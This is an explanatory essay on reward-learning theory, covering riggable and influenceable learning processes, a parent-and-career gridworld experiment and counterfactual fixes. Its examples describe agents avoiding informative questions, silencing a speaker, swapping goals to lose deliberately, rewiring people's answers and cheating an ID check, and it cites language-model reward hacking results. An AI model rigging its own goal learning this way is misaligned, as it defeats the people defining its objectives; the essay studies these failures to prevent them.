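If the learned reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control, each environment has its own fixed way of scoring histories. If one policy beats another under every candidate reward function, whatever happens, then it beats the other in every environment, and therefore on average. The agent is an ordinary decision-maker who is uncertain about a fact, and it never gains by avoiding free information.

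### Two priors for the parent example

Suppose the child is sure that its parents agree, so that μ_BB and μ_DD each have probability one half. Let η give R_B in μ_BB and R_D in μ_DD. If the child hears "banker" from either parent, it can rule out μ_DD, and the formula gives R_B probability 1. If it hears "doctor", the formula gives R_D probability 1. These values match ρ on all four histories, so the process is uninfluenceable, and asking a parent only reveals which world the child is in.

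Now suppose the child thinks the parents' answers are unrelated, so each of the four environments has probability one quarter. Assume a suitable η exists, and let x be the probability it gives to R_B in μ_BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

- After the child asks the mother and hears "banker", μ_BB and μ_BD are equally likely, and ρ makes R_B certain. The average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so x = 1.
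- After the child asks the father and hears "doctor", μ_BD and μ_DD are equally likely, and ρ makes R_D certain. By the same reasoning, x = 0.

This is a contradiction, so there is no such η, and the process is influenceable.

The proof works whenever the child gives μ_BD or μ_DB a nonzero probability, even if the four probabilities are not equal. So the rule that the first answer settles the child's goal is uninfluenceable only if the child is certain that its parents agree. The rule is unriggable whenever μ_BD and μ_DB are equally likely, which is much easier to satisfy.

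| μ_BB | μ_BD | μ_DB | μ_DD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | uninfluenceable |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | uninfluenceable |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | unriggable but influenceable |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | unriggable but influenceable |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | riggable |

The test gives the same result for the third and fourth rows, although the child's choice matters 2% of the time in one and 50% of the time in the other. A designer who wants to know how much influence the agent has must calculate it separately.

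The proof also works if the actions M and F are two ways of asking the same person, such as a neutral question and a leading one, rather than questions to two parents. μ_BD then describes a person who would answer "banker" to the neutral question and "doctor" to the leading one. An agent that accepts whatever answer it gets has an uninfluenceable learning process only if it is certain that the wording makes no difference to the answer.

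The designers can repair this by picking one of the answers in advance, for example by defining the reward as whatever the person would say to the neutral question. That depends only on the environment, so it is uninfluenceable for any prior. An agent that asked the leading question would have to work out how the person would have answered the neutral one. Armstrong and colleagues generalise this into a counterfactual method that works for any ρ. But the designers still have to decide which answer counts. If a person hasn't yet worked out what they want, and will do so partly in response to the agent, the environment contains many possible answers, and it may not be obvious that any of them is correct.

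### What an agent can do with an unriggable process

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess-playing agent to show why the difference matters. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets the reward function R_white, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets R_black, which is 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. The swap doesn't change which side it plays.

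This process is unriggable, because the agent has an even chance of each reward function whether or not it swaps. But it should swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose it would win 30% of its games against this opponent, with no draws. Its expected reward is 0.3 without the swap and 1 with it, because after swapping it can resign every game.

The swap makes the process influenceable, as the same kind of contradiction as before shows. In the environment where the coin lands heads, η would have to give R_white probability 1 to match the history without the swap and probability 0 to match the history with it.

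The earlier result that an unriggable agent never sacrifices reward with certainty doesn't help here, because the two reward functions always add up to 1 and therefore no policy can be better under both. The agent has no preference between the goals, but it gains by changing which goal goes with which side. The riggability test doesn't detect this because it averages over the circumstances in which the agent learns each goal.

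A variant of Cake or Death has the same structure, but the agent avoids information. Baking a cake and causing a death are each worth 1 if they are the right thing to do, and the agent considers them equally likely to be right. One task is easy and always succeeds, and the other is hard and succeeds one time in ten, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever task it picks, it succeeds with probability 0.55 and the task is right with probability 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.275.

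Now suppose the agent knows that someone it trusts is about to say, "The right task is the hard one." Hearing this will leave the agent undecided between cakes and deaths, so the learning process still passes the riggability test. But a success will now count only if the agent happened to pick the hard task, so its expected reward falls to ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. If the agent takes the statement into account only after hearing it, it would rather silence the speaker. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process would gain nothing by silencing the speaker.

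In 2017 Armstrong described a household robot that will either tidy or cook. A person will decide which, with both equally likely. Instead of waiting, the robot can choose between the two reward functions at random, with equal probabilities. This learning process is unriggable, but the robot may prefer to choose at random because it will then know its goal sooner.

Suppose the robot has ten hours, the person will choose the task after four, and each hour spent on the right task is worth 1. If the robot guesses until the person chooses, its expected reward is 4 × ½ + 6 = 8. If it instead sets its goal at random at the start, it can spend all ten hours on that goal and get 10. But that goal matches what the person would have chosen only half the time, so the expected value by the person's standard is 5.

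Extreme interventions can also pass. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists several things an AI could do when its values depend on how people answer its questions. It could avoid asking, ask casually or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. If the AI starts out undecided between two values, all of these leave its expected values unchanged.

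The last option works like the swap in the chess example, and an agent could plausibly benefit from it. People tend to ask for what is missing, so a household will ask for cooking when there is nothing to eat and for tidying when the house is a mess. A robot that reverses the requests will be asked to tidy a house that is already tidy.

### Theorem 4

Despite these differences, every unriggable process is closely related to an uninfluenceable one. Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper starts with a process ρ that is unriggable for a prior ξ. It proves that there is another process ρ′, and a prior ξ′ over a possibly different set of environments, such that:

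- ξ′ gives the same probability as ξ to every next observation, after any history and action.
- ρ′ gives the same expected reward function as ρ after every complete history.
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The new set of environments can always be the set of all deterministic ones. This makes the theorem plausible, because there are usually many more deterministic environments than histories. With two actions and two observations, an episode of two rounds has 16 complete histories and 64 deterministic environments. With three rounds, it has 64 histories and 16,384 environments. We have to choose a reward function for each environment so that the averages are correct for each history, and the large number of environments gives us plenty of freedom in that choice.

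The proof builds these reward functions by starting with the expected reward function before the agent has done anything. Then, for each action the agent could take, it adds the change that the environment's response to that action would cause. For the child who thinks its parents' answers are unrelated, the starting point is ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds ½R_B − ½R_D, which gives R_B, and hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount, which gives R_D.

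| Environment | Changes added to ½R_B + ½R_D | Reward function given by η′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | ½R_B − ½R_D, twice | 3/2 R_B − ½R_D | 14.5 |
| μ_BD | one of each, which cancel | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DB | one of each, which cancel | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DD | ½R_D − ½R_B, twice | 3/2 R_D − ½R_B | −3.5 |

The scores use the original values of 10 for R_B and 1 for R_D.

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in μ_BB or μ_BD. The average of 3/2 R_B − ½R_D and ½R_B + ½R_D is R_B, which is what ρ gives. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", it is equally likely to be in μ_BD or μ_DD, and the average of those two reward functions is R_D. The other two histories work the same way. The scores also match, since 14.5 and 5.5 average 10, and 5.5 and −3.5 average 1.

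The construction includes the effect of both parents' answers, although the child hears only one. This is harmless because the process is unriggable. The unheard answer is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", so its effect averages to zero. If the process were riggable, this effect wouldn't cancel.

This η′ avoids the earlier contradiction by using reward functions that the original process never learns. Both 3/2 R_B − ½R_D and 3/2 R_D − ½R_B give one career a negative weight, so neither is an ordinary mixture of the two. In μ_DD, the child would be penalised for anything that counts as success for a banker.

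The reward functions aren't unique either. Armstrong and colleagues give another solution, with 2R_B in μ_BB, 2R_D in μ_DD and zero in the other two environments. We can pick any reward function F for the environments where the parents disagree, as long as we use 2R_B − F where both would say "banker" and 2R_D − F where both would say "doctor". So infinitely many accounts of what fact the child is learning fit what it does.

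Sometimes the theorem also needs environments that couldn't exist. In a variant in the 2020 paper, the parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent's answer will count, and then it sees both. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in, so there are no others left to average over. In μ_BD the reward would have to be R_B if the child chose the mother and R_D if it chose the father.

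The proof gets around this by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments are equally likely, and the twelve impossible ones balance each other, so the child still sees each pair of answers with the right probability. If it chooses the father and sees that both parents wrote "banker", four environments fit what it has seen, and their reward functions average R_B. The process now meets the definition of uninfluenceable, but the "fact" it learns includes what the parents would have written if the child had chosen differently, even though they wrote their answers before it chose.

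Armstrong and colleagues summarise the theorem as an equivalence between the two properties when the set of possible environments is rich enough. But the theorem gives a different process with the same averages, and adding environments does not make the original process uninfluenceable. The one-round parent example already includes all four deterministic environments, and the contradiction proof still holds.

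### The equivalent process recommends the same behaviour

The value of a policy depends on ρ only through the expected reward function after each complete history. Since ρ and ρ′ have the same expected reward functions, they give every policy the same value, and Armstrong and colleagues note that they have the same optimal behaviour. The equivalence doesn't guarantee that this behaviour is what anyone wanted, because if an unriggable agent does something bad, some uninfluenceable agent does the same thing. This last point is an inference from the theorem, not a result in the paper.

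For the chess agent, we can construct the equivalent process without any strange reward functions. Suppose its goal is fixed from the start, and swapping changes how the coin lands instead of changing the goal:

| World (equally likely) | Fixed goal | Coin if the agent doesn't swap | Coin if the agent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | R_white | heads, so it plays white | tails, so it plays black |
| Y | R_black | tails, so it plays black | heads, so it plays white |

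The agent sees heads and tails with the same probabilities as in the original version and learns the same reward function from each history. The learning process is uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on whether the agent is in X or Y. The agent still swaps and resigns, because swapping puts it on the side it wants to lose.

Uninfluenceable processes can be bad in simpler ways too. A process that gives the same reward function after every history is uninfluenceable, but it learns nothing, and its fixed reward may be for something like making people smile, which gives the agent a reason to manipulate them. "Find out what this adult wants and do the opposite" is also uninfluenceable, and so is "do whatever this baby's babbling seems to ask for", if nothing the agent does affects the babbling. The test checks whether the learned reward depends only on facts the agent can't change,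 but the designers still have to pick the right facts.

They also have to describe the environment correctly. Worlds X and Y describe an ordinary coin poorly, because choosing to swap doesn't change how a coin lands. But the agent couldn't discover this by playing, since it sees only one toss, either with the swap or without it. Armstrong's 2018 paper calls two environments *equivalent* if a single agent can't tell them apart, and *counterfactually equivalent* if several agents sharing the same environment couldn't tell them apart either.

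In his example, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which has two equally likely outcomes. In one environment, the outcomes of the two actions are independent. In another, a single hidden starting state determines both. An agent that takes one action has an even chance of each outcome in either environment. Two agents who share the environment and take different actions can compare their results, and in the second environment some combinations never occur. The equivalent test for the children would be to have two siblings each ask a different parent. Theorem 4 preserves only what a single agent would see.

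### The diary and the ghost

Armstrong argued in 2021 that a process that is unriggable but influenceable is unstable, because it passes the riggability test only through a coincidence in the agent's beliefs, and new information will usually end that coincidence.

If the child thinks its parents' answers are unrelated, the process is unriggable only because μ_BD and μ_DB are equally likely. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary, which suggests that she is 70% likely to say "banker" but gives no information about the father's answer. The environments μ_BB and μ_BD now have probability 0.35 each, and μ_DB and μ_DD have 0.15 each. Asking the mother is worth 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. The process has become riggable, as it did when the child listened to the neighbour's gossip. The chess agent's learning process also becomes riggable if the agent sees the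 coin before deciding whether to swap, because it can then choose its goal.

Armstrong contrasts this with an uninfluenceable version in which a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child decides which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. There are only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and if they are equally likely, the child sees the same probabilities as before. But reading the ghost's diary would change what the child expects from both parents equally. If it made "banker" 70% likely, asking either parent would be worth 7.3. The parents' expected answers stay the same whatever the child learns about the ghost's opinion, because that opinion determines both answers. The same would be true without a ghost if the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand.

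This gives a quick check. We can tell the agent exactly which deterministic environment it is in, which is the most informative diary possible, and repeat the riggability test for each environment. If ρ passes every time, all the histories that can occur in a given environment lead to the same expected reward function. Assigning that reward function to the environment gives an η that matches ρ in expectation for any prior. In the child example, ρ passes in μ_BB and μ_DD but fails in μ_BD, because the mother's answer leads to R_B and the father's to R_D.

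A process can fail this check and still be uninfluenceable for a particular prior. Suppose the reward is whatever the mother would say if asked, but the child asks the father. If the child thinks the parents' answers are unrelated, it should stay undecided. But if we told it that it was in μ_BD, it should be certain of R_B without asking anyone, so a ρ that still leaves it undecided after asking the father would be out of date. A process therefore stays uninfluenceable after new information only if the agent counts that information as evidence and recalculates ρ from η.

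The test also depends on the prior, which may be wrong. Suppose a child firmly believes in the ghost, but its parents actually answer independently. Under the child's prior the process is uninfluenceable, so the child has no reason to prefer one parent to the other. It will ask whichever parent is more convenient, and in half of the cases the other parent would have given it a different career.

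## Running the test in a gridworld

To see what is lost when a child asks whichever parent is more convenient, we need a world in which asking takes time. Armstrong and colleagues built a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves one square per turn.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | empty | money | empty | empty |
| **Middle row** | father | start | empty | mother |
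| **Bottom row** | empty | stethoscope | empty | empty |

The agent can move north, south, east or west, and it asks a parent by entering that parent's square. The episode ends when the agent enters the money or stethoscope square, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps. The banker's reward function, R_B, gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor's, R_D, gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Neither function gives a reward for reaching the other object. Both subtract 0.1 for every turn, including the last, so a banker who goes straight to the money gets 9.9.

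The learning process ρ is the one from the parent example, with the fifty-fifty default for an agent that asks nobody. Only the first parent the agent visits counts.

The four environments, one for each pair of answers, are also the same. Armstrong and colleagues tried four priors over them: (1) the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor"; (2) both will say "doctor"; (3) the parents answer independently, each equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor"; and (4) the parents agree, with either answer equally likely. A replication of the last two cases should draw a new environment from the prior at the start of every episode. If one draw lasted for a whole training run, the agent would learn what its own parents say, and if they disagreed, it could then choose its career.

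### The two agents

For each prior, the experiment compares a standard agent, which uses ρ, with a counterfactual agent. The counterfactual agent treats as correct the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, here going east three times. The first two moves lead to the mother, and the third hits the wall and ends the episode. So the counterfactual agent treats the reward function the mother would name as correct, whether or not it actually asks her.

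Each agent has a *nominal value*, its expected score under the reward function it learns, and a *true value*, its expected score under the mother's answer. The two values are equal for the counterfactual agent.

### How the agents learn

Both agents use Q-learning, which course notes from Neuromatch, a teaching organisation, describe as learning from interaction "one transition at a time". The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total reward it will get if it takes a in s and then acts as well as it can. After each move, which brings a reward r and leads to a state s′, the agent updates one entry:

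Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (1/n) · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and it is zero if the episode has ended. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate from this move and the entry's previous value. The number n counts the updates to this entry, so the entry is always the plain average of all the estimates made for it so far.

On each turn the agent takes a random action with probability 0.1 and otherwise the action with the highest value in the table. Without the random moves, it could settle on the first tolerable route it found. These moves don't lower the values, because the update is calculated as if the agent takes the best action from s′ onwards.

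The state here has to include what the agent has heard as well as its position, since the money square is worth 10 to an agent that has heard "banker" and nothing to one that has heard "doctor". The problem is worse with an arbitrary ρ, because the agent then has to use the whole episode to assess any one action, as Armstrong explains in *reward function learning the learning process*. Such an agent can learn by Monte Carlo methods, which use the final score, but not by Q-learning.

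The gridworld avoids this because the agent's belief can take only three values: certain of R_B, certain of R_D, or split evenly between them. With twelve squares, that makes 36 states. It also helps that the two reward functions differ only in the reward they give on the last move, when the agent has nothing left to learn. If it could pick up the money first and ask a parent afterwards, the reward for the money would depend on an answer it hadn't heard yet.

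Armstrong and colleagues trained each agent 1,000 times for each prior and plotted the average estimated value, with one standard deviation around it, over the course of training. They don't give the starting numbers in the table or the length of training, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose them. Those choices affect how fast the agents learn but not the values they should end up with, which we can find by counting steps.

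### The four cases

Only four plans are worth considering. The agent can go straight for the money or the stethoscope, or it can ask one of the parents and act on the answer. The father is one step away, and from his square the money and the stethoscope are each two steps further, so that plan takes three turns. Going by way of the mother takes five. The standard agent values the plans as follows:

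| Plan | Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Both "doctor" | Independent answers | Parents agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the money | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Straight to the stethoscope | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask the father, then act | 0.7 | 0.7 | **5.2** | **5.2** |
| Ask the mother, then act | **9.5** | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first two rows are the same in every column because an agent that asks nobody stays undecided, whatever its parents would have said. For this agent, the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1. The standard agent chooses the largest number in each column. The middle-right entries average a banker's outcome with a doctor's. Asking the father gives 5.2, the average of 9.7 and 0.7, and asking the mother gives 5.0, the average of 9.5 and 0.5.

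The results Armstrong and colleagues report all agree with the count:

| Prior | Learning process ρ | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent | Standard agent's nominal value | Standard agent's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | riggable | takes the money: 9.9 | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | riggable | takes the stethoscope: 0.9 | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
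| Independent answers | unriggable but influenceable | asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Parents agree | uninfluenceable | asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes north without asking her. The standard agent asks anyway and reaches the same square four turns later, because ρ makes R_B certain only if the history contains her answer, even when that answer is predictable.

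The detour reduces reward by 0.4 whichever career is correct, so this agent sacrifices reward with certainty under its original reward functions, without any relabelling. Without the ten-step limit, a standard agent would visit a mother even 24 squares away, since the 49-step trip would score 5.1 against 4.9 for going straight to the money. The detour would add 4.8 in turn costs to get an answer the agent could have predicted at the start.

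**Refusing to ask.** If both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent expects the most reward when it asks neither and goes straight to the money. It expects 4.9 from doing this while undecided, but at most 0.7 if it asks either parent. By the mother's standard, the money is worthless, and the agent has spent one turn walking to it.

The process is riggable here even though the child is certain that its parents agree. That certainty made the process uninfluenceable in the one-round example, where the child had to ask one of them. In the gridworld the child can ask neither, and the test has to include that policy. Asking either parent gives R_D on average, while asking neither gives ½R_B + ½R_D.

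The fifty-fifty default is harmless only if it matches what the agent expects to hear. Suppose the parents always agree and say "banker" with probability p. Asking the father is then worth 0.7 + 9p to the standard agent and skipping the question is worth 4.9, so the agent stops asking once p falls below about 47%. At p = 0.4, for example, it takes the money for a nominal value of 4.9 and a true value of 3.9, although asking has a true value of 4.3. The agent can refuse to ask even when it is uncertain of the answer, though certainty makes the refusal starker.

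**Asking the nearer parent.** With independent answers, both agents ask somebody and do as they are told. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and gains 0.2 in nominal value by saving two turns. But what he says has no bearing on what the mother would have said. The four equally likely outcomes, by the mother's standard, are:

- Both would say "banker", and the agent takes the money: 9.7.
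- Both would say "doctor", and the agent takes the stethoscope: 0.7.
- The father says "banker" and the mother would have said "doctor": −0.3.
- The father says "doctor" and the mother would have said "banker": −0.3.

These average 2.45. The agent would have scored 4.9, twice as much, by ignoring both parents and taking the money. An unriggable process can still allow this loss, and a difference of two turns is enough to cause it.

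### Why independent answers are slow to learn

Armstrong and colleagues mention that the agents learn their best policies slowly in this case. The counterfactual agent has the harder task, because it must learn that asking the mother (5.0) is better than going straight for the money (4.9).

An undecided agent gets 4.9 every time it takes the money, so it learns that plan's value in one try. A trip to the mother yields 9.5 or 0.5, depending on her answer, so the agent needs many trips to estimate the average. Each result lies 4.5 from the average, so the typical error after N trips is about 4.5/√N. It takes roughly 2,000 trips to reduce the error to 0.1, the difference between the two plans. The standard agent, which chooses between 5.2 and 4.9, needs only about 225.

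Those trips may be rare. If the mother says "doctor" the first few times, the agent learns to prefer the money and then sets out towards her only when it makes a random move. If random moves are spread evenly over the four directions, that happens in about one episode in forty. An agent that starts with a run of "banker" answers corrects itself much faster because it keeps going back to her. The averaging in the update rule slows learning further, since the entry for an early step towards the mother still includes estimates from before the agent knew where the route led.

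### What kind of evidence this is

The final values can be worked out by hand from the rules of the game. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm, given only rewards and its own belief state, also finds these policies, including the bad ones. The 1,000 runs make that result reliable for this grid, but the band around the average measures only random variation in training. It doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in other environments.

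The comparison also depends on a standard that the designers chose. The counterfactual agent's reward is correct by definition, so that agent could score below the standard agent on true value only if it failed to learn. If the designers had treated the father's answer as correct, the standard agent's behaviour with independent answers would have been faultless, with a true value of 5.2. The experiment therefore measures how far the standard agent departs from the mother's answer, and does not test whether a child should do what its mother says.

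Some of the agent's behaviour depends on the rewards. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* remarked that giving an AI more points for killing people than for making cake sounds like a bad incentive scheme, and one could say the same of 10 points for banking and 1 for medicine. Suppose the stethoscope were also worth 10. The standard agent would no longer gain by choosing an easier goal, but it could still choose which parent to ask by distance. When both parents would say "doctor", it would now ask the father and get a true reward of 9.7, instead of refusing to ask. But when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it would ask the father because he is nearer, take the stethoscope, and score −0.3 by the mother's standard, down from 9.5.

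The theory concerns what the paper calls "one life" learning, in which the agent knows the relevant probabilities from the start. In the experiment, the agent learns over repeated episodes. Its belief resets to fifty-fifty at the start of each episode, but its table of values carries over. The standard agent avoids its parents because it asked them in earlier episodes and got less reward. In the real world, this is closer to a system that practises many times in simulation before release than to a child who makes one decision.

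The gridworld's small size hides other difficulties. The agent has only three possible beliefs, so it can update exactly and store every value in a table. Larger systems have to approximate, and Armstrong warns in *Learning and manipulating learning* that a mixture of Bayesian updating and function approximation is not proper learning and may be exploitable. The agent "asks" by entering a square. Outside a gridworld, somebody would have to define both "asking" and "parent", which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge is a problem far beyond their paper. They also expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but no person takes part in the gridworld, so nobody modifies the process there.

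Koen Holtman, commenting under the same post, doubts that uninfluenceability prevents influence as its name suggests, because of cases like the fixed reward for making people smile. The gridworld can't settle this, because its parents have no minds to influence and their answers are fixed before the agent's first move. The good result when the parents agree is therefore no evidence that the property would protect a real parent. Holtman prefers to look for restrictions on the actual environment before restricting the agent's beliefs about it. The four environments already contain one such restriction, and a version of the grid in which the agent could bribe the mother would be a more demanding test.

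### Replications and neighbouring experiments

Armstrong and colleagues suggested trying these learning processes on common benchmark problems, to see how general the pitfalls are, and looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the gridworld by late 2026, though later theoretical work has taken up the idea behind it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) lists the 2020 proposal among methods that focus on reward tampering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives its own definition of an uninfluenceable reward, as one that develops the same way under every policy as it would if the system did nothing. Neither the classification nor the definition shows whether the 2020 results hold in a larger world.

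The closest experiments use agents with fixed reward functions. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models through text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite in which some environments have a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. These correspond roughly to nominal and true value. In a task where a supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Leike, Orseau, Legg and the suite's other designers left out reward learning because they found it harder to specify as a gridworld.

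One of their results shows that a good score can be misleading. In a task that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.27, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption square after mistaking it for an item to collect. The standard agent's perfect score is similarly misleading because it depends on the parents agreeing. When they answer independently, the same agent following the same rule loses more than half its value.

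*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned a small reward for relieving built-in "needs", and some had an extra action that reset the needs directly. Relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 per episode, and on all 200 sampled layouts some route to the goal earned more, so the best policy still solved the task. Yet agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

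In the 2020 gridworld, the best policy is the problematic one, and Q-learning finds it. Counting steps would have given the wrong prediction for Metoyer's agents, which used a neural network and a different algorithm, and may also give the wrong one for an agent that learns its reward function at the same scale. Metoyer published the code, wrote down predictions before training, and reported that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. A replication of the parent gridworld could easily do the same, since the experiment has only 36 states.

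## Making a learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual

The counterfactual agent in the gridworld avoided the standard agent's mistakes because its designers had given it a learning process that its own moves could not affect. The same method works on any reward-learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions that a designer might give an agent about an envelope:

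- Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The writing is finished, so the agent can only find out what it says. This process is uninfluenceable.
- Maximise the reward that somebody will write in this envelope in the next hour. The agent can write the message itself, so this process is riggable.
- Maximise the reward that somebody would have written in the next hour if we had not switched you on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. This process is uninfluenceable again.

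### The construction

The method turns the last instruction into a procedure for any process ρ, however riggable.

1. Choose a fixed policy π₀, the default policy.
2. For each environment μ, work out which complete histories the default policy would lead to, and how probable each one is.
3. Apply ρ to those histories and average the results. This gives the probability of each reward function in that environment:

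P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

4. While the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which environment it is in, and averages these probabilities over those beliefs.

Step 3 does not use the policy that the agent actually follows. The resulting rule η therefore depends only on the environment, so the process is uninfluenceable by definition.

In the one-round parent example, let the default policy be to ask the mother. Then η assigns R_B in μ_BB and μ_BD, and R_D in μ_DB and μ_DD, so the reward function depends only on the mother's answer. If a child is 98% sure its parents agree and hears "doctor" from the father, it gives R_D a probability of 98%. The mother's diary, which made her 70% likely to say "banker" and so made the original process riggable, no longer gives the child a reason to prefer asking her, because asking either parent is worth 7.3.

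The designers should apply the method to a deterministic description of the environment. If they describe the mother who tosses a coin as a single random environment, step 3 assigns even odds to it. The child then asks her, as the default policy would have, hears "banker" and is still undecided.

### Choosing the default policy

The choice of default policy is the main decision, because it determines what the agent is trying to find out. When Armstrong proposed the method in 2017, he suggested two natural defaults. The agent could do nothing, as if nobody had switched it on, or follow a policy that only tries to learn.

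A counterfactual in which the agent does nothing works for the envelope, because somebody will write in it whether or not the agent exists. It doesn't work for the gridworld, where a parent speaks only when the agent enters their square. The derivation below uses the gridworld's rules to show what happens there. Armstrong and colleagues do not report it as a result.

Suppose the default policy goes straight to the money without asking a parent. When nobody has been asked, ρ gives even odds to the two reward functions, so the correct reward is ½R_B + ½R_D in all four environments. Under this reward, the money is worth 4.9 and the stethoscope 0.4, so the agent takes the money even when it is certain that both parents would say "doctor". Asking wouldn't help, because an answer only tells the agent which environment it is in, and the reward is the same in all of them. The process is therefore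 useless even though it passes both tests. The standard agent also took the money in this case, but its learning process was riggable, so the tests detected a problem.

A default policy that asks most of the time can fail in the same way. Suppose it asks the mother with probability d and otherwise asks nobody, and the agent knows that she would say "doctor". The banker's reward function then has probability (1 − d)/2, so taking the money has an expected reward of 5(1 − d) − 0.1, while taking the stethoscope has an expected reward of (1 + d)/2 − 0.1. The agent takes the money unless d is above 9/11, or about 82%. Because the banker's reward is ten times as large, even a small probability on the banker's reward function is enough to change the agent's choice.

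Counting steps in the same way gives the best behaviour for four possible defaults:

| Default policy | Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Both "doctor" | Independent answers | Parents agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | takes the money | takes the stethoscope | asks the mother | asks the father |
| Ask the father | takes the stethoscope | takes the stethoscope | asks the father | asks the father |
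| Toss a coin to choose a parent | takes the money | takes the stethoscope | takes the money without asking | asks the father |
| Ask nobody | takes the money | takes the money | takes the money | takes the money |

The experiment confirmed the top row. When the parents' answers are independent, the coin toss produces an agent that consults neither parent, even though it seems the fairest default. If that agent asked the father and heard "doctor", the banker's reward function would still have probability one quarter. The money would be worth 2.5 before turn costs and the stethoscope 0.75, so the answer would not change the agent's behavior. All four learning processes are uninfluenceable, so the formal tests provide no basis for choosing among them.

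The agent never has to carry out the default policy, so the default can include actions with large penalties. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that may sell alcohol only to adults. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times out of three. At the door, the robot can give a visitor a wristband, refuse one, or check the visitor's ID, which reduces its reward by 1. For one visitor in a hundred, a person then checks the ID, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot 1 for it. When the robot later serves drinks, it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

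The robot expects a reward of about 0.50 per visitor if it judges visitors by their looks at the door and 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it gives everybody a wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by rewarding each drink according to whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs, which is equivalent to whether the visitor is an adult. They prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are adults. Always checking IDs would score −1 per visitor under the original rewards, but the robot only has to reason about that policy, not follow it.

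However, honesty is only slightly better than cheating. The probabilities now give a value of 0.167 per visitor for going by looks, and 0.163 for giving everybody a wristband and then serving by looks. The robot no longer gains by cheating at the door, but only the rare human check makes honesty better, and a robot that learned these values approximately might not distinguish between them. Cheating would do little harm at the bar, because the robot would still refuse drinks to visitors who look too young.

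Armstrong pointed out that even a horrifying default, such as taking people apart to see what they prefer, might be tolerable. If the preferences found that way would condemn the procedure, the agent will leave people intact and try to deduce what it would have found. The 2019 version of a report by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter suggests a less extreme default, a policy trained in a sealed-off simulation until it is reasonably competent but still less competent than a human.

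Choosing a default is harder when the person has not yet settled what they want. In the discussion under the forum post *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter argued that people's preferences about the long-run future don't exist in enough detail at the start for an agent to discover them, and emerge only after long reflection. Someone replied that everyday preferences come out much the same under many defaults, while long-run ones depend heavily on the details of the imagined situation. Another commenter objected that a person's values must already be implicit in how their brain works, or they would have no reason to care what the reflection concluded. If that is right, different sensible defaults should mostly agree, but otherwise whoever chooses the default is partly choosing the person's values.

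### What the method needs and what it gives up

The agent must be able to work out what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this requires the mechanisms that produce the reward to be learnable and to work the same way in the real world and the imagined one.

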